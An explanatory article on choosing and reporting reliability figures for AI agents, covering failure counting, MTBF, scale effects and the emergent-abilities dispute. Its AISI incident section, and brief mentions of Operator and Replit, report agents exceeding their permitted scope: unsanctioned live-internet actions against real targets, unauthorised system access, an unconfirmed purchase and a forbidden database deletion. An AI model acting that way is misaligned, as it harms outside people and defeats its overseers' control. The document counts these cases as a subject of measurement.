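# Choosing, comparing and reporting reliability figures for AI systems

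## What does a reliability figure count?

A reliability figure describes how dependably an AI system does its work. The system may be a robot, a self-driving car or a language-model agent (a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps). The figure may be a percentage of tasks completed, a number of miles driven per failure, or the length of task the system can usually finish. People use these figures to choose between systems and to decide how closely someone has to watch one at work. Most of the vocabulary comes from reliability engineering, which developed around machinery and electronics. A stopped pump is usually obvious, but people often have to judge whether an AI agent has failed, and two careful people can count different numbers of failures in the same log.

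Engineers define reliability as the ability of an item to perform a required function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, give a close variant and add that no standard definition exists across industries. For AI systems, they define reliability as consistency of performance over time and under varying conditions. The difference matters because an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, acknowledge this, and on their measure of outcome consistency an agent gets full marks for a task if it always succeeds or always fails. Success rates and failure rates follow the engineering definition, since they count how often the system did, or did not do, what was required of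 it.

Anyone computing a figure from that definition must first specify the system, the conditions, the amount of use, and what counts as a failure.

For a language-model agent, the system is the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The same model in a different scaffold is a different system. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, define the system much more broadly, to include the data, the computing infrastructure and the people who develop, deploy and use it. Flehmig and colleagues define it more narrowly. They assume that the infrastructure works, which excludes hardware faults and failures of the interfaces through which programs call one another. A run lost to a cloud outage would therefore count as a failure under the broader definition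 but not the narrower one. Developers also keep replacing AI systems with new versions, and each version is a different system, so a figure collected over a year may describe several.

A run is one attempt by a system at one task. Conditions are the circumstances that can change a run's result, such as the type of task, the environment, the tools, the settings and the supervision. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, and it can be measured in runs, steps, hours or miles. It replaces the "stated period" in the engineering definition.

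### The main figures, on one example

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and fails in 20 of them. Its success rate, written p, is 980/1,000, or 98%. Its failure rate is failures divided by exposure, here 20/1,000, or 2% per run. Mean time between failures (MTBF) turns that fraction over: exposure divided by failures, 1,000/20, or 50 runs. When the unit of exposure is the run,

failure rate = 1 − p, and MTBF = 1/(1 − p),

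so the three numbers carry the same information. Whether a user can also expect about 50 good runs before the next bad one depends on further assumptions about how steadily failures arrive.

Engineers sometimes count nines instead, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The formula −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate, allows fractions, so 98% is about 1.7 nines. To reach three nines, the agent could fail only once in those 1,000 runs, rather than 20 times.

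Unlike these figures, the hazard rate depends on when during a run the failure came. It is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of work, given no failure so far. In symbols, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the density of failures at time t and S(t) is the probability of reaching t without one.

Suppose each of the 1,000 runs lasts two hours, with 15 of the 20 failures in the first hour and 5 in the second. All 1,000 runs enter the first hour, so its hazard is 15/1,000, or 1.5% per hour. Only 985 runs reach the second hour without a failure, so its hazard is 5/985, or about 0.5% per hour. Multiplying the chances of getting through each hour (0.985 × 0.995) gives the 98% success rate. An agent with 5 early failures and 15 late ones would have the same success rate and the same MTBF in runs, but it would lose more work because most of its failures would come after more than an hour.

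The unit of exposure also affects how good an MTBF looks. If failed runs stop, on average, halfway through the hour in which they fail, the 1,000 runs add up to 1,975 hours of work, and the MTBF is about 99 hours. That sounds rather better than "50 runs", although both figures describe the same record.

### When is a run a failure?

The number 20 was taken as given in the example. Mishra and colleagues define failure as any deviation from expected performance and leave the details to each field, since what counts as a failure differs between finance and healthcare. With agents, people can disagree about how to count several common kinds of run.

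An agent may make an error and then fix it, as when it runs a faulty command, reads the error message and runs a correct one. Taken literally, "any deviation" includes the faulty command, while a check of the final result would miss it. A sensible dividing line is whether the error had effects outside the run before the agent fixed it. A corrected typo in a draft only adds some time and cost. If an agent deletes customer records and restores them an hour later, the final state is correct, but customers have gone an hour without their data.

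Whether a retry counts as a new run depends on who starts it. If the scaffold automatically restarts a stalled attempt, the restart is part of the system, so the whole sequence is one run. If a user has to notice the problem and start again, the first attempt is a failed run and the second is a new one. Automatic retries are part of what a good system does. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent as robust to faults if it handles tool errors through retries or fallbacks instead of abandoning the task. But automatic retries can cause harm, since an agent that retries a payment after a lost confirmation may pay twice.

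Whether a run that needed human intervention counts as a success depends on whether the system includes the human. For a company that will always have a supervisor on duty, the system is the agent plus the supervisor, and a run that the supervisor rescues is a success with a labour cost. For a company that wants to leave the agent alone overnight, the same run is a failure. Testers of self-driving cars have long counted the interventions themselves, as "disengagements", in which the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes it. Mishra and colleagues cite studies that fitted software-reliability models to California's disengagement records. Such counts depend partly on the supervisor, because a cautious one will step into some runs that the agent would have finished correctly and an inattentive one will miss runs that needed help.

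Timeouts are hard to classify because they have several causes. The agent may be stuck, it may be slow but on course, or a tool may have stopped responding. Since the engineering definition includes a time period, a correct result that arrives after the deadline is still a failure to perform. But the tester chooses the deadline, and a longer one raises the success rate without any change in the system. Flehmig and colleagues would leave out a timeout caused by a broken interface. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of such faults separately. They run all the tasks normally, run them again with injected timeouts and error responses, and divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This seems the better approach where running the tasks twice is practical. Deleting timed-out runs is risky because long and difficult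 tasks are the most likely to time out, so the remaining set is easier.

When results can be partly correct, an evaluator must choose between giving partial credit and counting only the runs that meet a threshold. Suppose a programming task has ten tests. One agent passes nine of them in every run, and another passes all ten in 60% of runs and none in the rest. With partial credit, the first agent scores 90% and the second 60%. If a run succeeds only when all ten tests pass, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 60%. Flehmig and colleagues define their task success rate as the proportion of correctly executed tasks required to achieve a specified goal. Read literally, this is a partial-credit measure, because an agent that completes nine of ten necessary steps but misses the goal scores 90%. That score is useful to a developer who wants to know how close the agent came, but it can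 badly mislead a user who needs working software.

The hardest runs to classify are those in which the agent completes the task by a forbidden action. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, which made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. A program that checks only whether the item arrived would record a success. They therefore score compliance separately from task success, as the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a list of constraints, as judged by a language model. This works only if someone writes the list beforehand. Whether to count such runs as successes also matters for time horizons, because counting runs in which the agent cheated can only lengthen the horizon.

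Together, these decisions can change the reliability figure. Suppose the log of the 1,000 runs shows 980 successes and 20 failures. Of the successes, 920 were clean. In another 30 the agent repaired its own error, in 10 the scaffold restarted the attempt, in 15 a person stepped in, and in 5 the agent broke a rule but still reached a correct result. Of the failures, 6 were timeouts, 4 were partly correct and 10 were plainly wrong.

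| Counting rule | Failures | Runs counted | Success rate | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only plainly wrong results fail; timeouts drop out | 10 | 994 | 99.0% | 99 runs |
| Timeouts and partly correct results fail too | 20 | 1,000 | 98.0% | 50 runs |
| Runs with human help or a broken rule fail too | 40 | 1,000 | 96.0% | 25 runs |
| Runs with a restart or a self-repaired error fail too | 80 | 1,000 | 92.0% | 12.5 runs |

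The agent behaved identically in every row, but its MTBF varies by a factor of eight. The relevant figure for a company that wants to leave the agent alone overnight is 96%, because automatic restarts will still happen at night and human help won't. If one developer reports 98% and another reports 96%, and neither says what they counted, there may be no difference between their systems.

### Frequency and severity

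All the figures so far give every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues object to success rates because a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files each count as one failure. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from Replit, a software-development company, deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

The frequency of failures and their severity are separate quantities, and older engineering fields set targets that combine them. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This target covers only catastrophic failures, so an airline could have many faulty reading lights and still meet it.

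For agents, Rabanser and colleagues grade each run that breaks a constraint by its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of the runs with violations).

Reporting the violation rate and the severity weight separately is more useful than reporting only their product. An agent with minor violations (weight 0.25) in 100 of 1,000 runs has a product of 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 and a safety score of 0.975. An agent with grave violations (weight 1.0) in 25 of 1,000 runs has a product of 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.025, and so the same score. Few people would be indifferent between the two agents. Their scores are equal only because the weights treat a grave violation as four times as bad as a minor one, and counting violations cannot show that four is the right number.

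Average severity alone can also mislead. Suppose an agent has 80 minor and 20 grave violations, with an average severity of 0.4. If its developer eliminates all the minor ones, the average rises to 1.0 because only the grave ones remain, even though the agent has improved. The product correctly falls, from 0.04 to 0.02. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because, they argue, averaging would obscure rare catastrophes. They treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

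### Counting unsanctioned actions: the AISI case

A real case from the summer of 2026 involves nearly all of these choices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents attempt a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the test's scope and took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

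Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, contained at least one unsanctioned action. There were 19 such actions in total, or one per 6.4 runs. Both figures are correct, but the second counts actions rather than runs. A hasty reader could turn it into "16% of runs", which is nearly double the true share because the affected runs averaged 1.9 actions each.

The total also mixes very different models. AISI attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2, both in one run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions.

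| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions | Runs per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 17.5 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | none |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 6.4 |

No model had a rate near 8%. The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, and it would probably have been higher with more runs for Mythos 5.

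Other units are also defensible. AISI states that the 19 actions fell into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents, and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. It declared one security incident, which would make the rate one per 122 runs. The share of affected runs is probably the best of these figures for comparing models, because a run has a definite start and end, whereas the number of actions depends on how an analyst divides a continuous sequence. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left instructions and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them, so the nine affected runs of Mythos 5 are weaker evidence than nine isolated ones would be.

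The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way, so the analysts drew up their list of violations afterwards. AISI cautions that it cannot yet estimate the probability of such behaviour in other contexts, and the 20.9% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

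Separately from the count, AISI judged the severity of each event by its potential to cause real-world harm. Its investigation identified no resulting real-world harm, so a scale based on outcomes would put the whole episode near zero. That would give the agents credit for other people's vigilance, since the most serious attempts failed partly because people outside the test were alert. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

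Exposure was fairly easy to count for AISI, which knew it had made 122 runs. It is much harder to count in a separate review by Anthropic of incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company counts four incidents, but one of them comprised four runs against the same target, so there were seven runs in all. It found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security evaluation, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. After discovering a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, a rate of one per 120 million transcripts.

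The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, almost entirely because the wider search added transcripts where such an incident had little or no chance to occur. The narrower count is a better starting point for estimating the risk in a security test with a live connection, but the figure of one in 47,000 is rough because the fourth incident came from outside that count.

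## How can the choice of metric make the same gap look large or small?

Suppose one agent succeeds in 99% of its runs and another in 99.9%. The second agent's developer can truthfully advertise a success rate 0.9 percentage points higher, or ten times as many runs between failures on average. Both claims come from the same two success rates, so further testing can't show that one is right and the other wrong. Each metric makes some gaps look larger and others smaller, and a buyer has to work out which one fits the decision.

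### Six scales from one success rate

The simplest way to compare two success rates is to subtract one from the other. A gain of one percentage point then counts the same whether it takes a system from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%.

The ratio of two agents' failure rates can make the gap between them look much larger than the ratio of their success rates does. An agent that fails in 1% of runs fails ten times as often as one that fails in 0.1%, but the second agent succeeds only about 1.009 times as often as the first (99.9/99). The second agent can therefore be described as "0.9% better" or as having "a tenth of the failures".

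Doubling the mean time between failures (MTBF) means halving the failure rate, but subtracting one MTBF from another makes the same gap in success rate look larger for more reliable agents. At a success rate of p, the MTBF in runs is 1/(1 − p). Its slope is 1/(1 − p)², which is 4 at a success rate of 50% and 10,000 at 99%. A rise of 0.01 percentage points therefore adds about one run to the MTBF of an agent at 99%, and 0.0004 of a run at 50%.

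On a scale of nines, each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds one nine, whatever the starting rate, so equal ratios between failure rates appear as equal distances. The slope of the scale is 0.434/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a given difference in p looks larger near 100%, as it does with MTBF, but the effect is much weaker.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), the number of successes per failure. Their slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends. For strong systems, log-odds are roughly proportional to nines, but the two differ for weak systems. An agent that improves from 1% to 2% doubles its success rate, and its log-odds rise by 0.70, as much as from 98% to 99%. Its MTBF barely changes, from 1.01 to 1.02 runs.

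The last scale treats p as the success rate of one step in a longer job. If the job has n steps, any failed step makes the whole job fail, and steps fail independently, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. (When the n attempts are runs of the same task, this probability is called pass^k, with k = n.) The slope is npⁿ⁻¹. With 100 steps, the curve is almost flat until p reaches about 95%, then climbs steeply.

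| Scale | Formula | Slope in p | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative cut in failure rate | compares values of 1 − p | 1/(1 − p) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| MTBF in runs | 1/(1 − p) | 1/(1 − p)² | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Log-odds | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Nines | −log₁₀(1 − p) | 0.434/(1 − p) | 0.9 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Success over 100 steps | p¹⁰⁰ | 100p⁹⁹ | about 0 | 0.003 | 37 |

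Each scale has its own units, so the slopes can be compared only within a row. Four pairs of success rates show how the slopes affect the size of actual gaps.

| Pair | Gap in points | Ratio of failure rates | MTBF in runs | Log-odds | Nines | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 1.25 | 2 and 2.5 | 0 and 0.41 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.1% and 0.6% | both about 0 |
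| 90% and 95% | 5 | 2 | 10 and 20 | 2.20 and 2.94 | 1 and 1.30 | 35% and 60% | 0.003% and 0.6% |
| 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 | 2 | 100 and 200 | 4.60 and 5.29 | 2 and 2.30 | 90% and 95% | 37% and 61% |
| 99% and 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 100 and 1,000 | 4.60 and 6.91 | 2 and 3 | 90% and 99% | 37% and 90% |

In both of the middle pairs, the better system has half the failures, so the gaps are identical when measured by the ratio of failure rates or by nines. In percentage points, the gap between 90% and 95% is ten times as large as the gap between 99% and 99.5%, but in added runs of MTBF it is a tenth as large.

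The step columns depend heavily on the length of the job. Over 10 steps, raising per-step reliability from 90% to 95% adds 25 points to the job's success rate, while going from 99% to 99.5% adds only 5. Over 100 steps, the same changes add less than one point and 24 points, respectively. As a rough rule, halving the failure rate per step helps most when the expected number of errors in the job, n(1 − p), is a little above one. If it is much higher, the job nearly always fails even after the halving, and if it is much lower, the job nearly always succeeded already.

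### Systems keep their order, but improvements don't

Under a single condition, all of these scales rank two systems in the same order. The success rate, MTBF, log-odds, nines and pⁿ all rise whenever p rises, and the failure rate always falls. Rounding may hide the difference. For example, success rates of 50% and 60% per step both round to 0% over 100 steps. Averaging over several conditions can reverse the order, and so can measures that use information p leaves out, such as partial credit.

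However, the choice of scale can change which of two improvements looks larger. Suppose one team takes its agent from 50% to 60% and another goes from 99% to 99.9%. The first team's improvement is about eleven times as large in percentage points, but the second team's is larger on every other scale in the table.

For the same reason, anyone who claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down needs to say which scale they are using. Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at 20% and halves every year.

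| Year | Success rate | MTBF in runs | Nines | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 | 0.70 | about 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 95% | 20 | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 | 1.60 | 8% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 80 | 1.90 | 28% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 160 | 2.20 | 53% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 320 | 2.51 | 73% |

A chart of the success rate would show a plateau, with the annual gain shrinking from ten points to a third of a point. The MTBF grows exponentially, while the number of nines rises in a straight line. The last column stays near zero for two years and then rises sharply, as if the agent had suddenly learned to do long jobs, even though the improvement in year 3 was the same kind as in years 1 and 2.

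This arithmetic underlies an argument about whether larger language models are still worth their cost. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's step accuracy p is constant, its errors are independent and it never corrects itself. They show that the number of steps it can then complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Shrinking gains in step accuracy can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete.

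The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption by having models look up numbers in a supplied dictionary and keep a running total, one number per turn, without writing out intermediate reasoning. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model's share of error-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so pⁿ, with p taken from the first turn, would have greatly overestimated the share of error-free runs.

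Extrapolation also depends on the scale. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 14 models released over 18 months. In a post about the study, *New Paper: Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years. They reject that projection because they expect the jump from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the jump from 99% to 99.9%. If so, steady effort would add nines at a steady rate but never reach 100%. They acknowledge that this is a guess about how engineering difficulty grows, but it is more believable than a straight line that continues past 100%.

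### The MPG illusion

The best evidence that readers don't convert between scales in their heads comes from research on cars. In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, of Duke University, described an "MPG illusion", in which people judge fuel savings by the difference in miles per gallon (MPG), although the same difference saves much more fuel in an inefficient car. MPG has the same form as MTBF, with distance in place of exposure and fuel in place of failures. The fuel needed for a fixed distance is proportional to 1/MPG, just as the number of failures in a fixed number of runs is proportional to 1/MTBF.

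In their first experiment, 77 college students ranked five car replacements by their benefit to the environment, assuming 10,000 miles of driving a year. On average, the students ranked the change from 34 to 50 MPG first, although it saves 94 gallons a year and the change from 18 to 28 MPG saves 198. They also ranked 42 to 48 MPG, which saves 30 gallons, ahead of 16 to 20 MPG, which saves 125. Sixty percent of the students ranked the pairs exactly by the difference in MPG, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved.

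In a second experiment, 74 students said how much they would pay for more efficient versions of a $20,000 car that got 15 MPG. Their offers mostly rose in a straight line with MPG, so they offered too little for the improvements to 19 and 25 MPG and too much for a car that got 55.

The third experiment tested a remedy. Larrick and Soll asked 171 adults from an online panel to choose between replacing 100 town vehicles that got 15 MPG with ones that got 19, and replacing 100 that got 34 MPG with ones that got 44. The first option saves 14,035 gallons a year and the second saves 6,684. Of the people who saw only MPG, 25% chose the first option. Of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64% did. The remedy added only one line of text, but more than a third of the people who saw it still chose wrongly.

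These experiments didn't involve AI systems, and engineers who work with MTBF every day may do better than students do with MPG. But the arithmetic is the same, and AI reliability figures may mislead people more because they can span several orders of magnitude, while cars mostly get between 10 and 60 MPG. Raising an agent's MTBF from 10 to 20 runs cuts the failures in 1,000 runs from 100 to 50. Raising it from 100 to 200 runs cuts them from 10 to 5. The second improvement adds ten times as many runs to the MTBF but prevents a tenth as many failures. A company with one agent of each kind, equal workloads, and the budget to improve only one should usually improve the less reliable one.

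Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* points out that drivers can use MPG to work out whether they can get home before refuelling, but that gallons per mile is the better guide when buying a car. The US Department of Energy now puts both on fuel economy labels, with gallons per mile less prominent.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The best-known case in AI of a metric shaping a trend concerns abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as developers made language models larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example from three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for those that are absent in smaller models, present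 in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities could develop this way, developers might get no warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. They assumed that a model's chance p of getting one token (a word fragment or a digit) right rises smoothly with model size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the score is about pᴸ. If it counts the tokens that need correcting, a measure called token edit distance, the score is about L(1 − p). Smooth progress in p looks abrupt on the first score, which is the many-step scale from the table above, and gradual on the second, which is a failure rate multiplied by a constant.

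In the addition example, suppose every answer had three digits, each right or wrong independently of the others. The three models would then have got about 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right, which are the cube roots of their accuracies on whole sums. The second step in model size was also much bigger than the first, at nearly four doublings against one. Per doubling, accuracy on whole sums rose about three times as fast in the second step as in the first. Accuracy on single digits would have risen more slowly in the second step, so on these assumptions the jump disappears when digits are scored separately.

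Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by giving models of the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, then scoring the same answers by both accuracy and token edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased, whereas token edit distance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were above chance. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 0.1% will usually show up as 0%.

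Their second test used BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match with the target text and a multiple-choice grade. When they took Google's LaMDA models and replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps vanished. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. In one case, a small image network's error in reconstructing pictures fell steadily as the network grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff, the network seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

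A cutoff works differently from the power pᴸ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of model size and a test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, even though the hidden score keeps rising smoothly there. A deployment decision that requires a success rate of at least 99% works the same way, and so would a headline saying that agents "can now" do a job.

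Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and an answer of 37 is of little use. He granted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores in larger models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also pointed to tasks, such as transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where even the smooth measures had a sharp bend. Berti and colleagues add that token edit distance can be a poor measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 when the sum is 9724 counts as an error of only one token. They also object to a chart in the 2023 paper whose logarithmic axis makes a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

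The first of these replies is a strong argument about which metric to care about, but it does not support the stronger claim that something abrupt happened inside the model. That claim requires a jump that also appears on a continuous scale, and several later studies looked for such jumps.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of three sizes and tracked their performance against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, all three stayed near the chance level of 25% until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The same turning point appeared in the probability the models gave to the correct option and in the Brier score. But the Brier score had already been improving somewhat before that point, so it is weaker evidence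 of a turning point than the probability is.

A follow-up by some of the sceptics also complicates their original advice to prefer continuous metrics, which can remove an artificial jump and still be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Once they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, the correlation was that strong for about 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because that score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

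Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation. They made 80 copies of a small language model, reset the last layers of each with different random numbers, and trained them all on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% on MMLU because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. Under this explanation, the jump is real for any single model, but the probability of ending up in the successful group changes smoothly with scale. A researcher who trains one model per size could see either a jump or a smooth curve by chance.

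The dispute has continued into 2026. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) still treats apparent emergence as largely disappearing under smooth metrics. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt swings during training that persist when the measure is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, although performance on ten common datasets was stable. The evidence best supports a mixed verdict, in which the metric created some of the famous jumps but others remain on every scale researchers have tried. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this by claiming only that some reported abilities were mirages. A jump in exact-match success on a reliability chart is weak evidence of a sudden change in the system until someone has also plotted the step-level results.

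### Matching the scale to the decision

The difference in success rates is the right metric for comparing the total cost of failures, because multiplying it by the number of runs and the cost of each failure gives the money saved. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a year and loses $40 on each failure would prevent 500 failures and save $20,000 by going from 90% to 95%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would prevent 90 failures and save $3,600. The second improvement saves less than a fifth as much, even though it raises MTBF tenfold and the first only doubles it. If each failure cost $40,000, preventing the same 90 failures would save $3.6 million, so a small gap in percentage points can still be worth a lot of money.

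Volume also matters when someone sets a reliability target in nines. Rabanser and colleagues suggest three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) for autonomous agents in high-stakes settings. Over a million runs, three nines allow 1,000 failures and five nines allow 10. Whether either number is acceptable depends on the consequences of a single failure.

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is more useful than failure rate for deciding how long to leave a system alone, as long as failures are spread fairly evenly. Suppose an agent completes ten runs an hour and stops for help whenever it fails. With an MTBF of 10 runs, it interrupts its supervisor about once an hour, and with 20 runs, about once every two hours. At 100 runs, the average gap is ten hours, longer than a working day. Going from 10 to 20 prevents more failures than going from 100 to 200, but the supervisor still can't leave the agent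 alone for a working day.

For a long job that a single error would ruin, the relevant figure is pⁿ, where p is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps in the actual job. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time, and a user who starts again after each failure needs 2.7 attempts on average. At 99.9% per step, the job succeeds 90% of the time and the user needs 1.1 attempts on average.

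That comparison depends on errors going unnoticed until the end. If the agent, or a program checking its work, catches each failed step immediately and can repeat it without harm, the 100-step job takes about 101 step attempts at 99% reliability per step and 100.1 at 99.9%, a difference of less than one attempt. Buyers with long jobs should find out whether cheap checks between steps are possible before paying for a more reliable agent.

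## When is mean time between failures a good summary?

If an agent's MTBF is 100 hours, a manager can expect about 100 failures in 10,000 hours of similar use. This holds however unevenly the failures are spread, because MTBF is defined as hours of use divided by the number of failures. But managers often also want to know, for example, the chance that an agent left running at 6 p.m. will still be working at 8 the next morning. That chance depends on when failures happen, so it can differ greatly between two systems with the same MTBF.

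### Estimating MTBF when some runs are unfinished

Suppose a company tests ten monitoring agents for 100 hours. Four fail, at 12, 35, 60 and 93 hours, and the other six are still working at the end. The four failed runs add up to 200 hours and the six unfinished ones to 600, so the MTBF is 800/4, or 200 hours.

Averaging only the four failure times would give 50 hours, because it ignores the 600 hours that the other six runs lasted without failing. Counting those six runs as failures at 100 hours would give 80 hours. Statisticians call the unfinished runs "censored", meaning that their time to failure is known only to exceed 100 hours.

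The estimate of 200 hours is twice as long as any agent ran. It is reasonable only if the hazard rate stays the same after hour 100. If the agents all crash at hour 150 because their memory files fill up, this test could not have detected it.

The reason for stopping a run also matters. If a supervisor stops agents that look confused, the log will contain their hours but not the failures they would have had, and the MTBF will be too high. The formula divides by zero when there are no failures, and an estimate from four failures is very rough.

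### What a constant hazard rate adds

If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting through a short stretch of length dt is 1 − dt/MTBF. Multiplying these chances over all the stretches up to time t gives the probability of no failure by then:

S(t) = exp(−t/MTBF).

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) borrows this formula from safety-critical engineering and applies it to language-model agents, with the duration of the task as t.

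| Length of job, as a share of MTBF | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 69% | 50% |
| 100% | 37% |
| 200% | 14% |

If the failure rate is constant, only 37% of runs last as long as the MTBF. A few very long runs pull the mean up, and half of all runs fail before 69% of the MTBF has passed. An agent with an MTBF of eight hours is therefore a poor choice for an eight-hour night shift. It would need an MTBF of about 800 hours to have a 99% chance of finishing the shift without a failure.

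A constant hazard rate also means that an agent that has run for 90 hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started. This may not be true of AI agents. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested became less accurate as a task went on, so their hazard rate rose. Failures may also cluster around changes to the system. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites studies in which a new model version or new settings broke behaviour that had been stable. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether ordinary restarts, replacements and shutdowns break agents that are running correctly. If they do, a platform that restarts a hundred agents at once could cause a burst of failures.

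Suppose two agents run continuously and their developers update them every 1,000 hours. Each fails ten times between updates, so both have an MTBF of 100 hours. One fails at a steady rate, while the other has nine of its ten failures in the first 50 hours after an update.

| | Steady agent | Clustered agent |
|---|---|---|
| MTBF | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Failures in the first 50 hours after an update | 0.5 | 9 |
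| Failures in the other 950 hours | 9.5 | 1 |
| Chance of a clean first day after an update | 79% | 1% |
| Chance of a clean day later on | 79% | 98% |

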